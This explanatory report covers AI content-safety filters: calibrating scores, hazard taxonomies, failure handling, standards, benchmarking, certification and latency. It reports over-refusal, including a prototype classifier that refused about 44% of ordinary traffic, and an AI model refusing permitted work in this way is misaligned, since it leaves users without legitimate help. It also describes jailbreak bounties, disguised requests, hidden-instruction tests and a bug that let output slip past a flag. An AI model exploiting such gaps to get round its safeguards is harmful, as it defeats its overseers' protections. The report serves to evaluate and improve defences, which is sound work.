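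Scores cause their own problems, because 0.7 from one filter may mean something different from 0.7 from another. Suppose a builder tests a filter on a set in which half the items are harmful, and 70% of the items that score 0.7 turn out to be harmful. In a product where only 1% of items are harmful, the odds that an item with the same score is harmful are:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.024

The first fraction is the odds in the test, and the second corrects for how rare harmful items are in the product. If real messages otherwise resemble the test, only about 2% of items that score 0.7 would be harmful. A deployer that switches filters but keeps its old threshold could block far more people. Builders should therefore publish error rates at several thresholds so deployers can choose the error rate they want.

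The filter should give each category of harm its own score, because a deployer may want a low threshold for weapons and a high one for insults. It should report only what it found and leave the deployer's software to decide whether to block, replace or escalate the item, so that deployers can respond differently to the same result.

Written reasons for a filter's verdicts are useful, but a standard probably shouldn't require them. Developers told François and colleagues that they often couldn't tell why a filter had blocked something. SingGuard-NSFA offers a possible compromise, with one mode that writes out its analysis for auditors and human reviewers and another that returns quick results for live use. Deployers should still treat written reasons with some caution, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that had little to do with its verdict.

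### Shared names for harms

A hazard taxonomy is a numbered list of kinds of harmful content. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, publishes a common one called AILuminate. François and colleagues list nine of its categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialised advice, and defamation. Llama Guard 3's list has all nine, almost word for word, plus four more for privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and elections.

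Other filters divide harms differently. The table below gives the nearest category in four of the filters that François and colleagues compared. A dash means a filter has no obvious equivalent. Aegis is NVIDIA's filter.

| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | Aegis | WildGuard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Mental health crisis | Dangerous content, perhaps |
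| Politics | Elections | Political campaigning and misinformation | False or misleading information | – |
| Medical or legal advice | Specialised advice | Unauthorised advice | – | – |
| Copying protected work | Intellectual property | Copyright, trademark and plagiarism | Copyright violations | – |

These differences make it hard to compare filters. If Llama Guard 3 catches 90% of harmful items about elections and Aegis catches 80% of those about campaigning and misinformation, nobody can tell from these figures which is better at either task. A false claim about vaccines would count in the second figure but not the first.

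Differing categories also make training data harder to reuse. François and colleagues note that developers who combine datasets with different categories have to relabel them, which can be costly. If 50,000 examples carry the label "political campaigning and misinformation", somebody has to separate the false claims about voting from the false claims about vaccines before a builder can use them to train an elections filter. At one minute per example and $30 an hour, that costs about $25,000. If the labels require a doctor or a lawyer, it costs several times as much.

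Combining categories is much easier than splitting them, so a shared taxonomy should have several levels. AIR 2024, a taxonomy described by François and colleagues, divides four broad areas of risk into 16 groups, then 45 and finally 314. A builder with little data could report results at a broad level, and a specialist at a finer one. But very long lists leave few examples in each category.

Any list of risks will also miss new ones. Help Net Security reports that SingGuard-NSFA, which has its own taxonomy of 185 risks, can add a new category without full retraining. A team instead trains a small classifier on the numbers the filter uses internally to represent a text. The developers also attached such classifiers to Llama Guard 3, which raised its F1 score on their multilingual test of user requests by 17.6 points. If independent tests confirm this, different organisations could supply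 different categories for the same filter, though they would need access to its internals.

Instead of using a fixed taxonomy, a standard could let each deployer write its own policy. This would suit a hospital that wants frank answers about drugs. François and colleagues found that developers want to write their own policies and set exceptions, and they warn that existing taxonomies probably reflect the views of AI developers too heavily. But if every deployer writes its own policy, filter scores can't be compared across deployers, and a score of 90% might mean only that the policy was easy to apply.

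A standard could use the taxonomy to name the subject and the policy to decide what to block. A question about morphine would fall under the same heading everywhere, but the hospital's policy would allow it and the school's might not. Results would then be comparable by subject even where the rules differ. Communities could also add their own subheadings, such as one for insults based on caste. The standard would need to test whether a filter follows an edited policy, because Alloula and colleagues found that AI judges rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety changed.

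### When the filter fails or changes

Every filter will occasionally take too long to answer or stop working. The deployer can then let the unchecked item through, which engineers call failing open, or block it, which they call failing closed. Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked item is harmful, *H* the damage if a harmful item gets through, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when:

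*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If 1% of items are harmful, blocking everything while the filter is down makes sense only when a harmful item does more than 99 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That will be true of only some kinds of harm, but the filter hasn't sorted the unchecked items into categories, so the deployer has to set the rule by product or by action instead. A homework app could let text through, while a banking agent should stop every payment until the filter is working again. If people can make the filter fail on purpose, the share of harmful items will be higher than usual and the case for blocking will be stronger.

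The deployer can also choose something between the two, such as trying again, switching to a small backup filter, or passing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with requests that Fable's filter flags. Whatever it chooses, the log should record the item as "not checked" rather than "safe". The same applies to text too long for the filter to read.

An updated filter may block messages that the previous version allowed, even if nothing else in the product has changed. Each result should therefore include the version numbers of the filter and the policy, along with the threshold. If a customer complains in March about a message that the filter blocked in January, the deployer can then find out why.

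François and colleagues note that open tools protect deployers from unexpected updates, because a deployer that runs its own copy decides when to change it. But some deployers will never update. A subsidy contract could give the builder seven days to fix a serious flaw and the deployer another seven to install the fix. A hurried fix may contain new mistakes, so deployers must also be able to return to the previous version.

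Logs help a deployer correct the filter's mistakes, but they contain whatever users typed, including questions about their health. Keeping only the flagged items would protect most users' privacy but would leave out every harmful item the filter missed. To find some of those, the deployer could also keep a small random sample of unflagged items. With a million messages a day, a sample of one in 10,000 would give reviewers 100 messages to read. If the filter misses one harmful item in every thousand messages, the reviewers would find only about one every ten days.

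François and colleagues point out that many countries prohibit possession of child sexual abuse material, so a standard needs separate instructions for reporting and deleting it.

If the filter runs on its builder's computers, another company receives everything that users write. A deployer can avoid this by running the filter itself. The deployer can also remove personal details before sending the text, using a free tool such as Presidio, which finds names and credit card numbers in text and images. Removing them wouldn't work for a filter that looks for leaked card numbers, because the numbers would already be gone.

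The filter itself needs protection too, because an employee who can raise its threshold to 1 can switch it off without touching its code. A standard should require a second person's approval for such changes and a record of who made them.

### What official texts require

The most relevant European standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the standards organisation ETSI. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Because it covers AI systems in general, it deals with many of the issues that a filter standard would, but leaves the details open.

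| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Version control for models, data and other assets | Numbered interface versions and previews of changes | What counts as a new version of a filter |
| Updates | Security updates "where possible" | New security tests after a major update | Deadlines |
| Failure | A design that withstands system failure, and a recovery plan | A way to restore a known good state | Whether to block or let through |
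| Logs | Records of system and user actions | Analysis of the logs for unexpected behaviour | How long to keep them |
| Privacy | A notice to users about how the operator uses and stores their data | – | Whether a filter's builder may keep the text |
| Tampering | Published fingerprints of shared model components | – | Who may change a threshold |
| Documentation | A record of the system's design | Details of guardrails, limitations and likely failures | A common form |
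| Outside suppliers | A check of the supplier, and a risk assessment of each component | Making sure that the supplier follows the standard | How to compare filters |

ETSI doesn't specify a format for filter inputs, scores or categories of harm, so a deployer could comply fully and still have to rewrite its software to replace its filter.

Following a technical standard is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, a company that follows a type of standard called a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. ETSI doesn't describe its document as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

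The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions filtering more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety part, which gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5–15 companies. It covers models and not finished AI systems, so a bank that adds a chatbot to its website is outside its scope. However, developers also have to consider the software that others may build around a model.

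A developer that signs the Code of Practice must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead with a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering among the safety measures, alongside training models to refuse requests and releasing them in stages. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that suitable measures can include filtering training data, which is different from checking live conversations. The code gives large developers a reason to use filters, but they can build their own.

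Much of the remaining material is advice. ETSI's standard grew out of a voluntary code from the British government, which also commissioned a guide to applying the code (Sotiropoulos, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*). ETSI refers readers to a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and to two standards from the international body ISO, one on AI terminology and one on managing information security. It lists all of these as background, and organisations can comply with its standard without following them. FINOS advises financial firms to check whether a model's answers are unusually long, in an unexpected language or in the wrong format.

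### A specimen specification

A funder could fill many of these gaps by attaching a short specification to its contract. This invented example is for a Thai scam-message filter like the one in the contest described earlier.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Thai Scam Filter 2.1, with policy 5 and taxonomy 1.3 |
| Builder | A university company that sells no base model; public funding for maintenance until December 2029 |
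| Origins | Built from a small Qwen model; deployers should test for shared mistakes before using it to guard another Qwen model |
| Purpose | Finds text that would help someone to commit fraud in Thai; does not cover other languages, images or computer viruses |
| Access | Free to download; runs on the deployer's own computers |
| Input | The request, the answer, up to 20 earlier messages and any tool calls, with a label for the author of each part |
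| Length limit | 32,000 tokens; returns "not checked" for longer texts |
| Unfinished answers | Accepts numbered pieces and can reply "not yet" |
| Facts about the user | "Verified fraud investigator: yes" or "no"; never a name |
| Output | A score from 0 to 1 for each of four categories: false investments, impersonation, fake jobs and stolen accounts |
| Reasons | Available to the deployer on request, in Thai or English |
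| Threshold | 0.7 by default; the test report gives error rates for each category at five thresholds |
| Policy | Editable; a deployer could, for example, allow sample scams in a training course for bank staff |
| Failure | After half a second, tries once more; then blocks payments and bulk messages, and lets other text through as "not checked" |
| Updates | Fixes for serious flaws within seven days; 30 days' notice of other changes; support for each version for a year |
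| Logs | Scores, versions and actions for one year; the text of flagged items, and of one in 10,000 others, for 30 days |
| Privacy | The builder receives no text unless the deployer chooses to send a sample, and the deployer tells users about this |
| Protection | A published fingerprint for every file; two people must approve any change to the policy or threshold |
| Complaints | Users can ask for a human review and get an answer within five working days |

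## Measuring and certifying filter quality

The Thai scam filter's specification provides for a test report, and whoever pays for the filter needs to understand the report's figures. A tester runs the filter on items that people have labelled harmful or harmless and compares its verdicts with their labels. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

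recall = harmful items flagged / all harmful items

precision = harmful items flagged / all items flagged

Developers often combine the two into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter's F1 score stays close to the lower of its precision and recall. If 1% of items are harmful and a filter flags everything, its recall is 100% and its precision is 1%. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, but the F1 score is about 2%.

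F1 is a reliable guide to whether a filter's judgements are correct only if the product using the filter receives about the same share of harmful items as the test set contains, and it almost never does. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters, still treats F1 as reliable for this purpose.

### When harmful requests are rare

If a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of the harmful ones. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

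With *b* as the share of requests that are harmful, *R* as recall and *F* as the false positive rate:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

With the same threshold, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.97 on a test set in which half the items are harmful, compared with an F1 of 0.16 in the chatbot.

| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
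|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision, while catching every harmful request barely raises it. If a person spends a minute reviewing each flag, halving the rate also saves more than eight hours of work per million requests.

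Whether 9% of flags being correct is good enough depends on what the system does after a flag. Wrong flags do little damage if the system sends the request to a slower filter, but a lot if it closes the user's account.

Rates this low are hard to measure. When a filter makes no mistakes on *n* harmless items, a tester can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, the tester would have to run the filter on 3,000 harmless items without a single false alarm. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42% for the filter it introduces, but this is based on one mistake in 238 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 2.3%. For the chatbot above, that range corresponds to between 100 and 23,000 wrong flags.

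### The curve behind a single score

A filter that returns a score has a different recall and false positive rate at every threshold. Engineers plot recall against the false positive rate to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The two thresholds in the earlier example of a chatbot with 10,000 daily requests give two points on such a curve.

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure is popular but a poor guide for buyers, because most of the area lies at false positive rates too high for any product. Two filters' curves can also cross, so one filter may be better for a bank that can accept only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless items, and the other for a children's app that can accept one in 20.

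Testers can plot precision against recall instead, which makes false alarms easier to see. In the same example, precision falls from 62% to 16% as the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The curve depends on the share of harmful items, so testers have to use the share that the deployer expects.

If the tester uses only "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts, the test measures the filter at one threshold instead of a range of thresholds, and a bad result may partly reflect where the builder set it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten free filters this way. The Llama Guard models judged 97–99% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones, though they might have caught more with a lower threshold.

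Comparing filters only on false positives gives a perfect score to a filter that never flags anything. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, therefore highlights the best false positive rates only among filters that catch at least half of the harmful items.

### Specialised filters and general models

A deployer can also ask a general language model whether each request is harmful. Because general models already exist, it matters to a funder whether they work better than purpose-built filters.

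Using a general model as a filter seemed to work much better in 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six general models with five specialised systems. Its benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten to trick a model. GPT-4 came first with an overall score of 0.926 and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and flagged 18.9%. NeMo was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions.

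Some of the specialised systems did badly because the test asked them to do a different job. Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to override instructions, caught none of the plain harmful requests in six of eleven categories. (The paper's summary table gives it a 54.5% detection rate on plain requests, which the breakdown by category contradicts. Two columns seem to have changed places.)

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests they can identify as harmful. Mistral Large did this more than half the time. A deployer could stop many of those answers without an outside filter by separately asking the same model whether the request is harmful. A funder should therefore compare any new filter with this check as well as with the free filters.

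A year later, specialised filters looked much stronger. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The main test used 1,100 harmful requests in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones, and a second set paired most of these requests with answers. The team ran both tests five times. The table shows some of the leading systems and, for comparison, GPT-5.2's result on disguised requests.

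| Task | System | Type | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain requests | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Answers | Ministral 3B (Mistral) | General | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Answers | Qwen3Guard | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Answers | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
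| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Hidden instructions | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Hidden instructions | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On plain requests and answers, the differences between the best specialised and general systems were not statistically significant. General models did better on disguised requests. No general model caught more than 69.2% of hidden instructions, though the team had asked those models only to look for harm. The two studies tested mostly different products, so they don't show that any particular filter improved in between.

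Newer or larger general models rarely caught more disguised attacks than their older or smaller counterparts, but in five of six pairs they flagged fewer harmless prompts. When harm is rare, flagging fewer harmless prompts is more useful than catching more attacks, although GPT-5.4 still flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack.

Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false-alarm rate is impressive, but a filter with a true rate of nearly 1% could also raise no false alarms in 300 items. At that rate it would wrongly flag up to 10,000 of the million requests in the earlier example, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. The items were also easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. Running the same 300 items five times tests a system's consistency but doesn't add new kinds of harmless message.

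### Who ran the test

Many published scores come from the companies that make the filters. Help Net Security reports F1 scores above 94% for all four SingGuard models on three multilingual test sets, but these are the project's own figures, and nobody outside has reported reproducing them. Even an accurate F1 score doesn't show how often a filter flags harmless items. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter could score 94% by catching 94% of harmful items and flagging 6% of harmless ones, or by catching 89% and flagging no harmless ones. On a million mostly harmless requests, the first filter would raise about 60,000 false alarms.

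Developers can also raise reported scores by choosing how to count results. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. *Exstill* (2026), which reports its developer's results for its own filters, counts this label as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the higher score. Qwen3Guard's developers do the same in their own results. A deployer has to pick one reading and keep it, so the *BELLS-O* figures for Qwen3Guard, which use a single strict reading, are a better guide to real use.

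*Exstill* reports that the developer's larger filter came within a point of a Qwen3Guard model at detecting harm and, on one measure, flagged less than half as much harmless content. An outside tester should check the difference in harmless content flagged, because a buyer who looked only at detection would miss it.

Kuamr and colleagues at Enkrypt AI compared 22 systems and settings, including two of their company's own products. On one set of attacks that the team compiled, Enkrypt's commercial filter got a perfect F1 score of 1.000, against 0.840 for the best rival. The result may be correct, but a company choosing test items knows what its own filter is good at. The team also counted its own filter among the "balanced solutions". *BELLS-O* describes a similar problem with the AI Guardrails Index, whose publisher, Guardrails AI, sells filters and lists its own at the top of most categories.

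The Enkrypt paper's more trustworthy finding is that a single filter's score varied widely with the test. Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 across five sets of attacks. Microsoft's Azure filter scored between 0.01 and 0.82 on the same sets but 1.000 on three sets of ordinary or harmless prompts. A filter that flags almost nothing will always do well on harmless prompts, so scores on attacks and scores on harmless prompts each mean little alone.

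### Why a high score may not carry over

A filter can do well on a public test because its training data included the test items or close copies of them. Young tried to measure this by writing 145 new prompts and comparing results on them with results on 1,300 public prompts. Qwen3Guard, which later did well in *BELLS-O*, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young thinks training on public test items may explain the drop.

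There are other explanations. The new prompts may have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate work. All but ten were also harmful, whereas the public prompts included hundreds of harmless conversations, which filters usually let through. A fair test would use new prompts written to the same specification as the old ones. Young recommends judging filters mainly on how well they perform on new prompts, but a small drop isn't enough to show that a filter is good. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points, yet it was one of two filters that sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking it.

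Test items can favour a filter even if it has never seen them. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. The team had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests. After another model reworded those requests, the Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. Waibl and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise the writing style of a closely related model. Testers who use AI to write test items should therefore avoid models related to the filters under test.

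### Disputed labels

A filter's score also depends on whether the benchmark's labels are right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on the predecessor of Astroware's HaloGuard 2.0, describes a review of 1,420 cases in which the filter disagreed with a benchmark. According to the review, 77% of the filter's apparent misses were harmless items wrongly labelled as harmful, such as obvious exaggeration or mild jokes about groups of people. Only 3% of its apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes.

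If the developer is right, benchmarks make filters look much less accurate than they are. But the developer was reviewing its own filter, and it checked only the apparent failures. Such a review can raise a filter's score but never lower it, even though some of the apparent successes may also have rested on wrong labels. An independent tester should have people recheck a random sample of all the items without showing them the filter's verdicts.

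Some disagreements about what counts as a filter's mistake have no correct answer, so the tester needs to know who will use the filter before deciding. *BELLS-O* counts a harmless request written in the style of an attack as harmless, which is why Lakera Guard's false positive rate reached 81.9%. A bank might be happy to block such requests because its customers rarely write that way, but a company that employs security researchers would find the same filter unacceptable.

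### Languages, groups and context

*BELLS-O* leaves out long conversations, AI agents and real traffic. Many other benchmarks consist mainly of single English requests, and a filter that works on those may fail elsewhere.

An average can hide such failures. If 90% of a product's harmless messages are in English and 10% are in Polish, a filter that flags 0.1% of the English messages and 9.1% of the Polish ones has an overall false positive rate of 1%, yet it wrongly flags Polish messages about 90 times as often as English ones. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a Polish filter, reports that competing multilingual filters wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts under their own policies. The figure comes from a competitor, and the study can't show which filter caught the most harm, because people labelled only texts that at least one filter had flagged.

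Perspective API's old problems with German text and with words like "gay" are the same kind of failure. Testers can check for it by changing only the group named in a sentence, or only the sentence's language, and seeing whether the filter's result changes.

Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, ran a similar test but varied the policy instead of the message. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes how three language models answered 30 questions about asylum, each asked in English and Farsi. Three filters then judged the answers against an English and a Farsi version of a policy. The two versions meant the same thing, so the verdicts should have matched.

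The scores from one filter, Glider, moved by at least two points on a five-point scale in 22 to 32 of the 60 cases, depending on which model had written the answers. GPT-5-nano, a general model used as a filter, changed its verdict in 10–21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores moved by two points or more in at most two of the 60 cases, but it gave nearly everything high marks, so it may have been consistent only because it was lenient. Glider also sometimes flagged names that didn't appear in the answer.

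The study is small. One person supplied all the human scores, and the team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the changes could be random. It does include a good example of why context matters. A chatbot might tell a political refugee to contact their country's embassy. Most general policies would allow that advice, but it could lead to the person's arrest.

A filter can't check some answers, such as the deadline for an asylum appeal, from the text alone. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, reports on a session in which 35 people compared AI judges with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in some cases search turned up a factual error that the judge without it had missed. Tool use also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about four searches or other tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano usually made none. Pakzad argues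 that filters should get as much scrutiny as the models they guard, which seems right given how few people have checked these results.

### What a certificate would need

Most buyers can't test filters themselves, so a clinic would be better served by a certificate from someone who has tested the filter. The words "certified safe" would be almost useless to the clinic, because a filter certified for a homework app in English might be dangerous in a Polish hospital. The certificate should list the exact version and settings that the tester used, and the languages and use that the tests covered.

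Testers should describe the attackers they used, including how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the filter and whether they could see its scores. A filter that stops a curious teenager with ten attempts may not stop a paid team with a month to work, and no test can show that a filter will stop everyone.

Evaluators should report a filter's results separately for each kind of harm. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested filters on 32,460 items that people had labelled in 15 categories. They found that it is hard for a single filter to cover very different threats, because each needs a different line between safe and unsafe. A high average could therefore hide a weak result on weapons. Each category also needs enough items to measure recall precisely. If a filter catches 95 of 100 harmful items, its true recall could be from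 about 89% to 98%.

The certificate needs a cap on the share of harmless content a filter wrongly blocks, and the test needs enough harmless items to enforce that cap fairly. With a cap of 0.1%, a test of 3,000 items that allowed no mistakes would usually reject filters that exceed the cap, but it would also reject a filter with a true rate of 0.05%, half the cap, 78% of the time. With 30,000 items, the tester could allow up to 20 mistakes. A filter at the cap would then pass less than 4% of the time, and one at half the cap would pass about 92% of the time.

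A test of that size need not cost much. If a deployer can lawfully share 30,000 real messages, people need to read only the ones the filter flags, since nearly all the rest will be harmless. This shortcut works for false alarms but not for misses, for the same reason that the Polish study couldn't report recall. To measure misses, the tester has to collect harmful items on purpose. For biology or weapons this means paying specialists, which would take up most of the budget.

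The test items have to stay secret while the test is in use, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. As a compromise, *BELLS-O* released its data only to people who ask for access. A certifier could replace a third of the items each year and publish the old ones to let everyone see what the test had been like. If a filter did much better on older items than on new ones of the same kind, the tester would have reason to suspect that the builder had seen the older ones.

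Certificates should expire, and any change to the filter, its policy or its threshold should trigger a new test. The builder could run a short automatic check for small changes and repeat the full test once a year. A new base model is also a reason to retest, because an output filter that worked well on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

Neither a filter's builder nor its rivals should choose or pay the tester. Public money or a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could cover the fee instead, as long as it is the same whether the filter passes or fails. *BELLS-O* is the closest existing example. None of its authors sells filters, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the project a grant. It ranks filters but doesn't certify them, and its authors call it a snapshot.

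Laws about AI auditors won't necessarily fill this gap. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, which could make testers more trustworthy but wouldn't require anyone to test a filter. The 2025 version of SB 813, also in California, would let approved private bodies certify AI models and applications and give certified developers some protection in court. A certifier might assess a filter as part of a larger product, but the certificate would apply to the product as a whole. A law that made the largest developers hire auditors would reach the filters those developers rely on, but not one that a clinic had downloaded for an open-weight model. A funder can write the test into its contract without waiting for a law, as in the Thai contest.

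## Latency and computing cost

A clinic may switch off even a certified filter if it slows the chatbot or doubles the computing bill. Delay and cost are separate problems, because a filter that runs alongside the base model can add almost no delay while still using expensive processors.

### Where the delay comes from

An input filter that runs before the base model delays the first word of the answer while it processes the request. The delay is longer for a long document than for a short question.

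An output filter that waits for the complete answer causes a much longer delay. If a base model writes 40 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes four seconds to finish. The user could start reading almost at once without the filter, but with it they see nothing for those four seconds, even if the check itself takes only a few hundredths of a second.

Streaming filters avoid this wait by checking the answer as the base model writes it, but they may misjudge an unfinished sentence. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, and its mistakes on different passages are unrelated, it will interrupt about 1.6% of harmless 16-passage answers. To limit such interruptions, Lenin and colleagues made HaloGuard 2.0 stop an answer only when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

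If the filter runs on another company's computers, each check takes extra time to send the text there and return the verdict. Users may not notice one such delay, but a streaming filter repeats it for every passage.

### Running checks in sequence or in parallel

A deployer can avoid much of the delay by starting the input filter and the base model at the same time. If the filter takes 65 milliseconds and the base model takes 104 to produce its first word, the user waits 169 milliseconds when they run in sequence and 104 when they run together. If the filter flags the request, the system discards the answer, which wastes a little computing. An AI agent can't run the filter alongside a payment in this way, because the money might be sent before the filter finishes.

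*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements for output filters. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of roughly a sentence each, and the filter took 36 milliseconds per check. The last column below follows from those averages and ignores the time the base model needs to read the request.

| Arrangement | Extra time to finish, at 40 tokens a second | Extra time to finish, at 320 tokens a second | Wait for the first visible words, at 40 tokens a second |
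|---|---|---|---|
| One check after the complete answer | 36 ms | 36 ms | About 4 seconds |
| A pause for a check after every chunk | 576 ms | 576 ms | About 0.3 seconds |
| A check on each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms | 102.5 ms | About 0.3 seconds |

At 40 tokens a second, the base model needs 250 milliseconds to write a chunk, so each check finishes long before the next chunk is ready and only the final check adds delay. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, so each check finishes slightly late and the delays add up. Yu and colleagues got these results by replaying stored answers in a simulation, which leaves out the queues that form when many people use a service at once.

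Suppose sending text to an outside supplier's computers and back adds 60 milliseconds to each check, for a total of 96. At 40 tokens a second, only the last check still delays the answer under the parallel arrangement. At 160 tokens a second, each check finishes about 34 milliseconds late, and the whole answer arrives about 0.6 seconds late. A supplier might therefore be able to run its filter remotely for a slow base model but need to install it beside a fast one.

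*Predict, Don't React* (2026) assesses latency by dividing the filter's decision time by the time the base model takes to write a token. If the ratio is below 1, the filter decides before the next token would reach the user. If it is above 1, the user receives the answer at roughly the filter's pace. A filter that keeps up with a large model may fall behind when the deployer switches to a smaller, faster one.

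Stopping a harmful answer early also saves some computing. Yu and colleagues' filter stopped unsafe answers after 5–27% of the text, depending on the test set. The saving would be small in a product where nearly all answers are harmless.

### Published response times

Developers time different things, so their figures are hard to compare. *Protect* (2025) describes a filter for businesses that gives its verdict before its explanation, so that the explanation doesn't delay the verdict. *ADTGuard* (2026) measures how much a streaming filter slows down the whole answer. The table adds figures for HaloGuard 2.0 and SingGuard-NSFA in its quick mode. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre processor.

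| Filter | What the builder timed | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Verdict on a text | Median | 65 ms |
| Protect | Verdict on an image | Median | 107 ms |
| SingGuard-NSFA | Verdict on one item | Models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters | 45–57 ms |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | One step of one answer | One H100, after 512 tokens of text | 22.2 ms |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | One token of each answer, with 64 answers at once | One H100, after 512 tokens of text | 0.37 ms |
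| ADTGuard | Extra wait for the first token | 128-token request | About 22 ms |
| ADTGuard | Extra wait for the first token | 2,048-token request | About 25 ms |
| ADTGuard | Extra time for each later token | 1,000-token request | About 2.3 ms |

Help Net Security doesn't state the hardware or text length used to measure SingGuard's times, so a buyer can't tell whether they would apply to a long conversation on an ordinary server.

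The 60-fold difference between HaloGuard's 22.2 and 0.37 milliseconds probably reflects lower cost more than shorter waits. If the team got 0.37 by dividing the time for one step among the 64 answers it covered, the full step took about 24 milliseconds, and each user still waits that long for a verdict. The deployer saves money because one processor can guard 64 users. A filter with that step time could keep up with a base model that writes 40 tokens a second, but it would have to check several tokens at a time to keep up with one that writes 80.

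Small delays add up over a long answer. With ADTGuard running, a 512-token answer to a 1,000-token request took 10.8 seconds instead of 9.6, about 12% longer.

### Anthropic's 2025 system

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of the cost of running strong filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that stop Claude from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. An input filter checked each request. An output filter rescored the answer at every token and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold, so users could still read answers as Claude wrote them.

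An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make the prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

The team traced one apparently successful report to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. At 40 tokens a second, that is about three seconds of text. Testers therefore need to time the complete system, including how quickly it stops an answer after a flag.

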